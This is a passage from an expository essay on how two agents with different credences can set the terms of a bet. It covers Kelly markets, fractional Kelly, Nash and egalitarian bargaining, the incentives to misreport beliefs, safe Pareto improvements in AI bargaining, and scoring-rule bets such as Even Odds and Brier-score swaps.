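Two bettors can't do nearly as well, because it may be that neither is close to the truth. A's wealth relative to B's is multiplied by 1.8 each time the event happens and by 0.2 each time it doesn't, so A gains on B in the long run only if the event happens more than 73% of the time. If the true figure is 70%, B ends up with nearly all the money, and these transfers of wealth move the price from its opening value of 0.70, which was exactly right, to 0.5.

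### Staking a fraction of the Kelly amount

Many bettors stake only a half or a quarter of what the Kelly rule recommends, a practice called fractional Kelly. The rule tells someone who gives a 60% chance to an event at even odds to stake 20% of their wealth, and *Never Go Full Kelly*, a forum post, suggests that most people would find this too much. Staking too little also reduces growth less than staking too much. If 60% is correct, staking 10% keeps three quarters of the growth that a 20% stake would give, while staking 40% eliminates it. Bettors often overestimate their edge, so most implementations use fractional Kelly, according to *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems.

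Beygelzimer and colleagues give a neater justification. Staking a fraction *λ* of the Kelly amount is exactly the same as staking the full amount with a credence of

*λc* + (1 − *λ*)*p*,

a weighted average of the agent's own credence and the market price. If A and B both use half Kelly, the price stays at 0.70, and A bets as if it held 0.8 and B as if it held 0.6. The number of claims halves, but A still expects growth of 0.080, more than two thirds of the full amount. The forum post reads the fraction as a judgement about information: half Kelly suits a bettor who knows about as much as the market but knows different things. A commenter replied that this is simply full Kelly after learning from the price, which is right, although a bettor who always uses one half never learns whether it deserves more weight than that.

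Deferring to the market doesn't protect a bettor whose forecasts are accurate by the wrong measure. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) construct a three-way event with true probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%. The market gives 80%, 10% and 10%, and a forecaster gives 64%, 32% and 4%. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster has the better expected Brier score. A full Kelly bettor using the forecast still loses 28% of its wealth on average, largely because the forecast gives the most likely outcome only 4%. Kelly growth depends on log loss, which penalizes that mistake much more heavily than the Brier score does. For a forecaster with the better Brier score, Gu, Kagan and colleagues propose buying claims in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. They prove that this makes an expected profit if the market is liquid enough that the purchases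 hardly move the price. A and B can't count on that, because they have only each other to trade with.

AI agents have had trouble applying the rule. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five models from spring 2026 each bet through a simulated season of English football five times. Every model lost money on average, and the best lost 8%. The main cause was that the models' forecasts were worse than the bookmakers', and the bookmakers' margin of about 5% made the task harder. Poor staking added to the losses. In seven of the 25 runs, the model wrote code for Kelly stakes but never used it when placing bets. One of these models, Kimi K2.5, wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function, then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

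### Does every view get a fair share?

Some defenders of the Kelly rule argue that it is fair, which would be a reason to use it even for a bet that happens only once. On this view, A's wealth belongs to two possible owners, one in the world where the shipment is punctual and one in the world where it is late. A gives the first a 90% share and the second a 10% share, and each owner bets its share on its own world. Their bets partly cancel, and the remainder is the Kelly bet. An agent that maximises expected money would instead give one owner all the wealth, much as a bare majority can win everything in an election. The owners would also agree on the Kelly split under Nash bargaining, which the next section applies to A and B.

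The argument's best point is that it shouldn't matter whether people bet separately or as a group. Suppose an outsider will buy or sell claims at 0.60. As Kelly bettors with 1 each, A buys 1.25 claims and B sells 0.42, a net purchase of 0.83. If they form a partnership with wealth of 2 and a credence of 0.7, the partnership also buys 0.83. Now suppose they maximise expected money and stake all they have. Separately, A buys 1.67 claims and B sells 2.5, a net sale of 0.83. As a partnership, they would instead buy 3.33.

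*Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) makes the comparison with elections exact. It studies equally rich traders who start from even odds and then each receive a private clue of known reliability. If the traders maximise expected money, the price is above one half exactly when most of them think the event more likely than not. If they are Kelly bettors, the price is their mean credence, so strong opinions count for more. With five traders at 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the price is 0.40 in the first market and 0.52 in the second, where the trader at 0.9 outweighs the mild doubts of the majority.

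However, giving each trader a fair share of influence may not produce the best estimate. In another of their examples, one trader puts the probability at 0.8 and three put it at 0.4, so the Kelly price is 0.5. Multiplying the odds, which is the correct way to combine independent clues, gives about 0.54.

The argument for the Kelly rule shows that it weights beliefs consistently by the money behind them, but not that the resulting bet divides the gains fairly. An agent with three times the money gets three times the influence over the price, whether the money came from good forecasts or from a rich owner. That seems reasonable if the aim is to test hypotheses against each other, with wealth as the record of past success, but it is harder to defend as fairness between a large supplier and a small buyer. More influence over the price isn't a benefit either, since the agent with more of it got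 the worse terms in the table above.

### Understating a credence

The clearing price assumes that each agent takes the price as given and ignores its own effect on it. This is a fair approximation for one trader among thousands but a poor one for A, whose money is half the market. Suppose A reports 0.8 instead of 0.9 and B is honest. The price falls to 0.65, and A now stakes 0.429 to win 0.231. By its true credence of 0.9, its expected growth is

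0.9 ln(1.231) + 0.1 ln(0.571) = 0.131,

up from 0.116, while B's falls from 0.087 to 0.047. A bets less than it would like at that price, but the better price more than makes up for it. Its best report is about 0.82, which raises its growth to 0.132.

B can do the same by overstating its credence. If each agent chooses its best report given the other's, A reports about 0.85, B reports about 0.65, and the price is 0.75. This is the price given by the geometric mean of their true odds, as in the previous section. The same is true for any two equally rich Kelly bettors who both shade their reports this way. The shading shrinks the bet from 0.95 claims to 0.53. A's expected growth falls to 0.061, just over half of what it would be if both were honest, while B's rises to 0.096, so A would agree to mutual honesty but B would not.

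*The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2016) studies a two-person exchange of two goods, which has the same mathematics as this market if the goods are money-if-event and money-if-not. It shows that if the other side is honest, lying about one's preferences can multiply one's payoff by at most e<sup>1/e</sup>, or about 1.44. For a Kelly bettor, the payoff is the level of certain wealth it would find as good as the bet. A's best lie raises that by less than 2%, far below the general limit. *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2016) found that the gain from manipulation shrinks to zero as such markets grow, but a negotiation between two agents is as small as a market can be.

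### Hidden wealth, borrowed wealth and other attitudes to risk

A can also get the better price by hiding wealth instead of lying about its credence. If it truthfully reports 0.9 but hides 40% of its wealth, the price is again 0.65 and A again stakes 0.429, exactly as if it had reported 0.8. Chen, Deng and Tang (2022) note that buyers in such markets can profit by misreporting their money as well as their preferences. Staking 60% of the Kelly amount also produces the same bet, so B can't tell from the terms whether A is lying, hiding money or just being careful. Requiring deposits before anyone states a credence doesn't solve this, because A can deposit only 0.6.

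Deposits do help against an agent that overstates its wealth. If A has 1 but declares 2, the price rises to 0.767 and A's stake under the rule is 1.143, more than it owns. An honest Kelly bettor would never stake that much, since losing would ruin it. An agent playing with borrowed money might, because part of the loss would fall on B or the lender. The higher price would then be worth less to B than it appeared.

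The rule also assumes that both agents want to maximise the logarithm of their wealth. If A cares only about expected money, it stakes everything it has, and a Kelly-betting B will match that stake at a price of 0.75. If instead B cares only about expected money, the price falls to 0.50, where B expects to gain nothing. In both cases the bolder agent gets the worse price, because its willingness to bet more pulls the price towards its own credence.

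Beygelzimer and colleagues also mention constant absolute risk aversion, under which an agent's willingness to risk a given sum doesn't depend on its wealth. In a market of such agents, the price is a weighted geometric average of their beliefs instead of an arithmetic one. If A and B are equally cautious in this sense, the price is 0.75, and making one of them richer doesn't change it. A large company negotiating a small contract may well behave more like this than like a Kelly bettor, since its willingness to risk a $10,000 penalty is unlikely to double when its bank balance does.

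## Nash bargaining over the terms of a bet

A Kelly market sets the terms of a bet from how much each agent would buy or sell at a given price. Bargaining theory instead starts from how much each agent would gain from each possible deal, compared with no deal. For a bet, these are the agents' subjective gains.

### The product of the gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can benefit from cooperating in any of several ways but have to agree on one. He set each person's utility at zero if they don't cooperate, so that every possible deal becomes a pair of gains. He then looked for a rule that met four conditions. The two should never settle on a deal if another would give both of them more. If every deal has a mirror image with the gains swapped, they should gain equally. Their choice shouldn't depend on the units of either person's utility, which are arbitrary.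 And if they would choose a certain deal from a set, they should still choose it when other deals are removed.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions, which is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains. For *n* claims at price *p*, A and B would maximise

*n*(0.9 − *p*) × *n*(*p* − 0.5).

The product of A's and B's gains has no maximum if both are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected money, and can stake as much as they like. Doubling any bet doubles both gains and so quadruples their product. Nash's proof assumes that the possible gains are bounded, which requires either a limit on the stakes or some aversion to risk.

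Suppose each agent has a ceiling of 1. At any price above 0.50, A reaches its ceiling first, so A stakes 1 and the agents only have to settle *w*, the amount B pays if A wins. A expects to gain 0.9*w* − 0.1, and B expects to gain 0.5 − 0.5*w*. A needs *w* to be at least 0.111 to break even, and B needs it to be at most 1. The product of their gains is zero at both limits and largest halfway between them, at *w* = 0.556. A therefore stakes 1 to win 0.556, which is a price of 0.643. A's subjective gain is 0.40 and B's is 0.22.

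The Nash price matches the equal-return price here only because B's credence is one half. If B's credence were 0.6, the Nash price would be 0.72 and the equal-return price 0.69.

### Two other rules

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of axioms leads to a different unique solution. Their rule gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum gain. A's maximum is 0.80, at a price of 0.50 where B gains nothing, and B's is 0.444, at a price of 0.90. The Nash terms already give each agent half of its maximum, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also gives a price of 0.643.

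The egalitarian rule makes the two gains equal, which gives the midpoint price of 0.70 again. A stakes 1 to win 0.429, and each expects to gain 0.286.

The egalitarian rule differs from the other two because it drops the condition that units don't matter. Under the ceilings, the best available pairs of gains lie on a straight line between 0.80 for A with nothing for B and 0.444 for B with nothing for A. If units don't matter, we can rescale both maximums to 1, which makes the agents' positions symmetric, so each should get half of its maximum. The egalitarian rule counts a dollar of expected profit for A the same as a dollar for B, so it doesn't allow this rescaling.

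Ignoring units makes sense when two people want different kinds of things, such as apples and a quiet life, but A and B both measure their gains in dollars. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a report on cooperation between agents in causally disconnected universes, argues that splitting gains equally is meaningful only if the parties share a currency that is worth the same to each. By that standard, the egalitarian rule suits A and B. Nash found that his own rule also gives both people the same money profit when they can pay each other.

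Because of the ceiling, A and B gain different amounts. Suppose A could pay B a fee on top of its stake. They would maximize their total gain by trading two claims at 0.50, which yields 0.80, and A would pay B half of that. Each would gain 0.40, and the fee and the bet together would amount to two claims at 0.70. But A would lose 1.40 if the event didn't happen, which is more than it agreed to risk. Without the fee, the agents can shift gains only by changing the price, and then one agent's gain doesn't fall by the same amount as the other's rises. Moving from the egalitarian terms to the Nash terms lowers B's gain by 0.063 and raises A's by 0.114.

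Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule differ over the fourth condition, which concerns removing some of the available deals. Suppose B lowers its ceiling from 1 to 0.6. B risks only 0.556 under the Nash terms, so those terms are still available. The lower ceiling removes only some bets that were worse for B.

| Rule | Price if both ceilings are 1 | Gains of A and B | Price if B's ceiling is 0.6 | Gains of A and B |
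|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.643 | 0.40, 0.22 | 0.643 | 0.40, 0.22 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.643 | 0.40, 0.22 | 0.692 | 0.30, 0.28 |
| Egalitarian | 0.700 | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.700 | 0.29, 0.29 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky price rises because the most A can hope for has fallen from 0.80 to 0.48, while B's maximum is unchanged. This is arguably fair to B, whose prospects have held up better. But B now profits by announcing a low ceiling, even if it could afford a higher one. Under the Nash rule, B gains nothing from this unless it announces a ceiling below 0.556.

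The Nash rule has its own weakness when one side can add copies of itself. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* considers three players dividing a surplus of 1, two of whom have the same goals. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives half of the surplus to the shared goal, and the Nash rule gives it two thirds. The paper counts this in the Nash rule's favour, on the grounds that two players should weigh more than one. For software agents it looks more like a loophole. If A's owner sends two copies of A to bargain, still with one ceiling of 1 between them, A's gain enters the product twice. The price falls to 0.587 and A's gain rises from 0.40 to 0.53, though nothing else about the bet has changed.

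Models of haggling also support the Nash rule. In the best-known model, reviewed in the same report, the two sides take turns making offers, and after each refusal there is some chance that the talks collapse. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the deal that rational players reach approaches the Nash solution. This gives a reason to expect two patient, well-informed negotiators to agree on the Nash terms, whatever one thinks of the axioms.

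### Agents that dislike risk

Agents that value the logarithm of their wealth don't need ceilings, because none of them would ever risk everything. If A and B have a wealth of 1 each, and A stakes *x* to win *y*, their gains are

A: 0.9 ln(1 + *y*) + 0.1 ln(1 − *x*)

B: 0.5 ln(1 − *y*) + 0.5 ln(1 + *x*)

The product of the two agents' gains is largest when A stakes 0.675 to win 0.271, a price of about 0.714. The gains, measured as expected growth rates, are 0.103 for A and 0.100 for B. They are much closer together than in the Kelly market, where they were 0.116 and 0.087. Expected money profits were equal in the Kelly market but are now 0.18 for A and 0.20 for B.

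If A has three times B's wealth, the Nash price is 0.773, compared with 0.80 in the Kelly market. Moving from the Kelly price to the Nash price raises A's growth from 0.037 to 0.053 and lowers B's from 0.223 to 0.172. Bargaining therefore reduces the disadvantage of being richer, but B still gets most of the growth.

When the two agents have equal wealth, the Kelly market also maximises a product, obtained by multiplying together the amounts of certain wealth that each agent would find as good as its bet. This product measures each agent's position relative to having nothing, whereas Nash's measures it relative to not betting.

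### What happens if there is no deal

The same difference matters far more for risk-neutral agents. Eisenberg and Gale's model of pooled (parimutuel) betting also maximises a product measured from total loss. *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (Brown and Lin, 2012) restates the model's conditions, which are that every bettor spends its whole budget and bets only on the outcome where its credence is highest relative to the share of the pool already bet on it. Exactly one set of prices satisfies these conditions.

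Suppose A and B each put 1 into the pool. A bets on the event at any price below 0.90. B is indifferent at 0.50 and would bet against the event at any higher price. If B put any money on the event, the price would rise above 0.50, and B would want to move that money to the other side. So A bets on the event, B bets against it, and the price is 0.50. A expects to gain 0.80 and B expects to gain nothing.

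| Price | Product measured from no bet | Product measured from total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 × 2 × 0 = 0 | 1.80 × 1.00 = 1.80 |
| 0.643 | 0.40 × 0.22 = 0.089 | 1.40 × 1.22 = 1.71 |
| 0.70 | 0.29 × 0.29 = 0.082 | 1.29 × 1.29 = 1.65 |

The last column counts B's original 1 as part of its gain from the deal, so giving B no profit lowers the product only slightly. Counting it this way is reasonable at a racetrack, where the money is already in the pool, but not between two agents that could keep their money. B's credence here is 0.50, but it would gain nothing at any credence from 0.5 to 0.9, because the price would equal that credence.

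With a large crowd, the results are less lopsided. Brown and Lin show that if bettors arrive one at a time and each puts a dollar on whatever looks best at the current odds, the odds converge to the same kind of equilibrium. When credences are spread around a favourite in a common bell-like pattern, the favourite's price is below the average credence. They suggest this partly explains why favourites at racetracks tend to return more than longshots.

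An agent may also have a better alternative to the bet than keeping its money. Suppose a bookmaker sells claims at 0.80 and buys them at 0.50. A could stake its 1 with the bookmaker and expect to gain 0.125, while B would expect to gain nothing. Nash bargaining now divides only the gains beyond these amounts. The price falls to 0.615, A's gain rises to 0.46 and B's drops to 0.19, even though neither deals with the bookmaker.

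Garivaltis (2019), in *Nash Bargaining Over Margin Loans to Kelly Gamblers*, calculates how the interest rate on a loan depends on what happens if the two sides fail to agree. An investor who follows the Kelly rule borrows from a broker to buy more shares. When the stock market grows at 9% a year and the broker can borrow at 3%, the two agree on a rate of 4.2% if the fallback is no loan. But a profit-seeking broker would instead fall back on posting a monopoly rate of 5.44%, at which the investor would borrow less. With that fallback, they agree on 4.52%. Under both agreements the investor holds shares worth 3.17 times its own wealth, so the fallback changes the interest rate but not the size of the loan.

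The same doubt applies to A and B. If their talks failed, A could still offer a price of 0.51 and leave, and B would accept if it cared only about expected profit. "No bet" is a natural fallback only if neither agent can commit to a final offer.

Nash's problem also assumed that neither side could affect the other without its consent. This holds for two bettors but not for the supplier and the buyer, since the buyer could threaten to move all its orders elsewhere unless it gets a good delivery clause. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* distinguishes a fallback where each side pursues its own interests from one that each side chooses to improve its bargaining position. Bargaining from such threats can leave an agent worse off than if all the agents had pursued their own interests.

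### What a lie earns

Nash assumed that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". A's credence is part of its preferences over bets, and B may have nothing but A's word for it. If A reports 0.6, the rule has it stake 1 to win 0.833, at a price of 0.545. By its reported credence A gains only 0.10, but its true gain is

0.9 × 0.833 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.65,

up from 0.40. B's gain falls from 0.22 to 0.08. In a Kelly market A's best lie was a moderate one, because a lower reported credence also shrank its bet. Here A stakes 1 whatever it reports, so it does better the closer it gets to B's credence without crossing it.

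B has the same incentive in the other direction. If it reports 0.8 while A is honest, it raises its true gain to 0.41. *Equilibrium in risk-sharing games* (2014) finds a similar pattern among institutions that trade risks and choose which probabilities to report. Each institution reports a less favourable assessment of its own portfolio than it believes, and understates the downside risk of its counterparty's.

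An agent can also gain by lying about its fallback. If A invents another offer worth 0.30, the Nash rule splits only the gains beyond 0.30. A's gain rises by half of whatever it invents, in this case to 0.55. But B can lie too. If A claims 0.50 and B claims 0.20, no bet within their ceilings satisfies both claims, and they lose a deal that would have suited them. Fallbacks are at least easier to check than beliefs, since A could show B the bookmaker's quote.

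Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied bargaining as a game in which each side reports a utility function and may misreport it. When two people divide a guaranteed sum of money, the Nash rule favours the less risk-averse one, so each has a reason to appear less risk-averse. In a bet, appearing more risk-averse can help instead. Suppose A and B are both risk-neutral, with ceilings of 1, but B claims that this 1 is all it owns and that its utility is logarithmic in wealth. The rule then treats large losses as very harmful to B, so A has to stake 1 to win just 0.32. B's true gain rises from 0.22 to 0.34.

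If A makes the same claim and B is honest, A gets a better price, 0.62, but has to bet less to keep up the pretence, and its true gain falls slightly, to 0.38. B gives up less by pretending to be cautious, because its ceiling wasn't limiting the bet. Pretending to be bold is far riskier. If A values wealth logarithmically but poses as risk-neutral, it must stake everything it owns under the rule, and by its own estimate it has a 10% chance of ruin.

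### When the agents accept different rules

Even honest agents may disagree about which rule to use. A does better under Nash's rule, where it gains 0.40, and B does better under the egalitarian rule, where it gains 0.29. There are reasonable arguments for both rules. If A refuses any price above 0.643 and B refuses any price below 0.70, they will not bet.

Giving way would reward the other side for holding a convenient view of fairness, even though it would solve the immediate problem. As a compromise, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes that you accept terms you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the terms you consider fair. In his example, you think each side should get 12, and the other side thinks it should get 13 and you should get 11. You would refuse 11 for yourself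 and 13 for them, but you could accept 10 for yourself and 11 for them. That wastes some of the gains, but both sides do better than the 8 each they would get without cooperating. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises this to games with more players, each with its own set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

Udell (2022), in *Abadarian Trades*, describes a version that uses chance. An agent always accepts an offer it considers fair, and accepts an unfair one with a probability low enough that the proposer expects less than a fair offer would give. Suppose A considers the Nash terms fair and B offers a price of 0.70. B would gain 0.286 instead of the 0.222 that A considers fair, so A accepts with a probability just under 0.222/0.286, or 78%. B then expects slightly less than 0.222 and would have done better to offer 0.643. If B considers equal gains fair and A offers 0.643, B accepts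 with a probability just under 71%, for the same reason.

If both agents reason this way, they can do better than flipping coins. One reply to Yudkowsky's post suggests giving each agent what the other considers its fair share. A would get the 0.286 that B's rule allows it, and B the 0.222 that A's rule allows it. An ordinary, slightly smaller bet achieves this, with A staking 0.857 at a price of 0.675. Neither agent gains by adopting a greedier idea of fairness, because neither controls its own share. Another commenter pointed out that a spiteful agent could cut the other's share without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's version imposes a small penalty for each step away from fairness, which discourages spite but wastes more of the gains.

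All of this depends on knowing what the other side really gains. If A falsely reports a credence of 0.6 and proposes a price of 0.545, a B that follows Nash's rule will consider the terms fair and always accept them. In the comments on Udell's post, Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem of false utilities, and Tom Shlomi, defending the method, agreed that it remained open. Another commenter objected that refusing a profitable bet makes sense only if the other side can anticipate the refusal or learn from it. If A refuses a stranger that has already committed to its terms, A gives up the bet and gets nothing in return.

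Commitments of this kind are easier for software than for people. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes two AI agents that each choose a program to negotiate for them. A program can respond to what it learns about the other program. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. Each agent can also commit in stages and decide how much to learn about the other before committing. If the programs make incompatible demands, each agent takes its fallback. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will converge on the Nash solution or any other, or that they predict each other's commitments well.

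The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example of how bargaining can go wrong. Two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of something, and because verification takes time, neither learns of the other's demand until it's too late. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center proposes work on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents negotiate that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with, even if they disagree about what is fair.

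One such change is a renegotiation clause. A's program still demands the Nash terms and B's still demands equal gains, but if the demands clash and both programs contain the clause, each proposes an outcome better than no bet, and they adopt it if the proposals match. The agenda cites a 2024 result that gives conditions under which all agents would choose the same improvement, leaving each at least as well off as if it had fully conceded. A would gain 0.286 by conceding and B would gain 0.222, the same as from the smaller bet at 0.675. However, the Center considers several of the conditions doubtful. It also warns that agents may demand more initially if they expect to lose less from a clash, so an agent might sensibly refuse the clause unless it knew that the other's demands would have been the same without it.

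Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, take a different approach, which they illustrate with a version of Chicken, the game in which each player wants the other to swerve. If neither swerves, each gets −9. Before playing, the players agree to play with tokens instead, and to take real actions and make payments according to the result. They choose these actions and payments so that every payoff becomes half its original value plus 2.5. A 5 stays at 5, a 1 becomes 3 and a −9 becomes −2. This rescaling doesn't change anyone's incentives, so the players should make the same moves as before, and both do at least as well whatever happens.

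The standoff between A and B is a kind of Chicken, but this trick doesn't help them if the Nash bet and the egalitarian bet are both possible results. Both bets are already Pareto optimal, so a safe improvement has to leave their payoffs unchanged. Any rescaling that keeps two different payoffs fixed for each agent keeps all the others fixed too, including the payoffs when both insist and there is no bet.

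Sauerberg and Oesterheld handle such cases by adding an outside bettor. In their symmetric game of Chicken, if both players dare, they lose a total of 24 relative to the best outcome. They can instead commit to take the best outcome whatever their tokens are, and sell the bettor, in advance, the right to receive 24 whenever both tokens are "dare". If each player dares one time in six, that right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, which the players share. Only the bettor needs to estimate how likely it is that both tokens are "dare". A and B could in principle sell a claim on their own deadlock in the same way, but the scheme assumes that players can pay without limit, and A may have nothing left after staking its ceiling.

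There is usually more than one safe improvement, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. In simulations of tens of thousands of random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make choosing among them harder, because players can use payments to shift gains from one to the other. They treat this choice as another bargaining problem, in which the players play the original game if they can't agree, and use Nash's solution as one of the measures of its difficulty.

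## Two-agent bets built from scoring rules

Under the averages, the Kelly rule, and Nash bargaining, A can get a better price by reporting a credence closer to B's. Shrinking the bet at the right rate as the reports converge removes this incentive. One way to find that rate is to replace the single bet with many small ones.

### A small bet at every price

Suppose the agents set up 99 small bets of one claim each, at prices of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. Each agent reports a credence, and a program offers on its behalf to buy at every price below that credence and sell at every price above. A small bet goes ahead if one agent is buying and the other is selling. If A's credence is 0.9 and B's is 0.5, A buys from B at the 39 prices from 0.51 to 0.89. A pays 27.30 for its claims, an average of 0.70 each, and B risks 11.70. Each expects to gain 7.80.

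A's report determines which small bets A takes but doesn't change their prices. If A reports 0.95, it also buys at 0.90, where it expects to break even, and at the four prices from 0.91 to 0.94, where it expects to lose, so its expected gain falls to 7.70. If A reports 0.60, it pays only 0.55 per claim on average, but it gives up thirty claims that it expected to profit from, and its expected gain falls to 3.15. If A reports 0.40, the program makes it sell nine claims for an average of 0.45 when it values each at 0.9.

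Honesty is best for A whatever B reports, because an honest A takes exactly the small bets it would have accepted one at a time. This improves on the midpoint rule, under which A's best report depended on what it thought B would report.

A still does best to report its true belief if it suspects that B knows something it doesn't, as *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) proves for a closely related scheme. Suppose A raises its report just enough to switch from selling to buying at some price. If B's report is below that price, A buys one more claim. If B's report is above it, A sells one fewer. Both changes leave A with one more claim at the same cost, so whether the change is worth making doesn't depend on B's report. A may still have a reason not to bet with a better-informed B at all.

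### The Even Odds rule

Scott Garrabrant's 2014 post *Even Odds* arrived at the same rule by a different route. Garrabrant wanted a bet in which both sides expect the same profit and neither gains by lying. Equal gains require the midpoint price, so only the number of claims remains to be settled. Write *a* and *b* for the two credences and *n* for the number of claims, which depends on the reports. If A reports *r* while B is honest, A's subjective gain is

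*n*(*r*, *b*) × (*a* − (*r* + *b*)/2).

Starting from an honest report, suppose A raises *r* very slightly. It gets some extra claims, each worth (*a* − *b*)/2 to it, but it pays more for all *n* of them, because the price rises by half as much as the report. Honesty is best only if these effects cancel:

(d*n*/d*a*) × (*a* − *b*)/2 = *n*/2.

The solution is that *n* must be proportional to *a* − *b*. B's incentives give the same condition, so the constant of proportionality can't depend on either report. Garrabrant chose it so that the largest possible stake, when one agent reports 1 and the other 0, equals the ceiling *d*. That makes the number of claims 2*d*(*a* − *b*), and the stakes are

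A: *d*(*a*² − *b*²)

B: *d*((1 − *b*)² − (1 − *a*)²).

With credences of 0.9 and 0.5, A stakes 0.56*d* and B stakes 0.24*d*. Each expects, by its own credence, to gain *d*(*a* − *b*)², or 0.16*d*. With a ceiling of $12,500, the rule would produce the delivery clause with its $10,000 penalty and $3,000 surcharge.

If A reports *r* instead of *a*, its gain becomes *d*((*a* − *b*)² − (*a* − *r*)²). A therefore loses *d*(*a* − *r*)² by lying, whatever B reports. If *a* is 0.9, A loses 0.01*d* by reporting 0.8 and 0.09*d* by reporting 0.6.

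The formulas look different in the original post, where *p* is Alice's credence in the event and *q* is Bob's probability that the event *fails*. It is easy to use Bob's credence in the event for *q* by mistake. One commenter on *Even Odds* did this with credences of 60% and 30% and a ceiling of $25, setting *q* to 0.3, and got stakes of $6.75 and minus $6.75. With the correct *q* of 0.7, the stakes are $6.75 and $8.25.

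The 99 small bets follow the same rule at a different scale. They spread the claims evenly over prices, so the number traded is proportional to the gap between the credences, and the average price is the midpoint. One claim per price corresponds to a ceiling of 50, for which Even Odds gives 40 claims rather than the 39 from the small bets. The difference disappears as the steps between prices get smaller.

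### Swapping Brier scores

The third way to describe the bet is probably the easiest to remember. After the outcome is known, each agent pays the other *d* times its own Brier score. In the comments on *Even Odds*, a user called DavidS described this as "Each puts in the square of their surprise, then swap." If the shipment is on time, A's score is 0.01 and B's is 0.25, so A gains 0.24*d*. If it is late, A's score is 0.81 and B's is 0.25, so A loses 0.56*d*. These are the Even Odds stakes.

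The Brier score appears because it adds up an agent's losing small bets. An agent that reports *x* buys at every price below *x*, and if the event doesn't happen, it loses the price of each claim. With claims spread evenly at a rate of two per unit of price, it loses

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> 2*t* d*t* = *x*²,

which is its Brier score. If the event happens, the agent loses on the claims it sold above *x*, and those losses add up to (1 − *x*)². *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives this calculation for people who act on a forecast once it passes some threshold, with the threshold in place of the price. When A and B swap scores, the small bets on which they took the same side cancel, and the claims between 0.5 and 0.9 remain.

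The swap also makes it easy to show why honesty is the best policy. A receives B's score, which it can't affect, and pays its own. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so A expects to pay least if it reports its true credence. Any other proper scoring rule would also work. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, had already proposed such payments, in which each forecaster's score is compared with the average of the others', and had named betting as a use for them. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) built on a version weighted by wagers to combine the forecasts of language-model agents.

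If two agents put up equal sums, a swap may be the only kind of bet that rewards honest reports. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* proves that the rule must be a swap of some proper score if it is budget-balanced, treats the agents alike, responds smoothly to their reports and makes honesty strictly best. The agents then only have to choose which score to use.

Swaps also work with more than two outcomes, such as delivery in each of several weeks. Each agent then adds up the squared gaps for all the weeks, including those in which the shipment doesn't arrive. The two subjective gains are still equal, because both are proportional to the sum of the squared differences between the agents' credences.

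### Putting more claims at some prices

The argument for honesty also holds when the number of claims varies by price. If there were ten claims at 0.80 and only one at 0.60, an honest A would still take exactly the bets it liked. Each way of distributing the claims across prices gives a different proper scoring rule, and Lambert and colleagues show that every smooth proper rule comes from some such distribution.

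The logarithmic score is the log loss from the discussion of Kelly betting. Its density of claims at price *t* is proportional to 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is 4 at a price of 0.50, about 11 at 0.90 and about 101 at 0.99. If A and B swap logarithmic scores, A wins ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 if the event happens and loses ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 if it doesn't. The average price is about 0.73. A expects to gain 0.37 and B expects to gain 0.51.

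A's winnings and losses in the swap are the logarithms of two numbers from the Kelly market, where A's wealth relative to B's was multiplied by 1.8 if the event happened and by 0.2 if it didn't. Tammet and colleagues explain that this is because the logarithm of a Kelly bettor's wealth grows by an amount that depends only on the odds and the outcome, minus the bettor's own logarithmic score.

B does better than A in the logarithmic swap because more of the claims are near 0.90 than near 0.50. On a claim at 0.89, A expects to make almost nothing and B expects to make 0.39. A claim at 0.51 favours A by the same amount, but there are fewer of those. The Brier score spreads the claims evenly, so for each claim that favours B, another favours A equally.

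No other distribution gives equal gains for every pair of credences. Suppose two agents have equal gains, and each credence moves outward by the same tiny amount. The existing claims become slightly more valuable to both agents, by equal amounts. The new claims at the top are worth almost nothing to the buyer and the whole gap between the credences to the seller, while the new claims at the bottom are worth the whole gap to the buyer and almost nothing to the seller. The gains therefore stay equal only if there are as many new claims at the top as at the bottom. Since this has to hold for any two prices, the claims must be evenly spread. *The only symmetric inaccuracy measure is the Brier score* (2020) proves a more general version: given some standard conditions, only the Brier score makes the accuracy you expect to lose by adopting someone else's credences equal to the accuracy they expect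 to lose by adopting yours.

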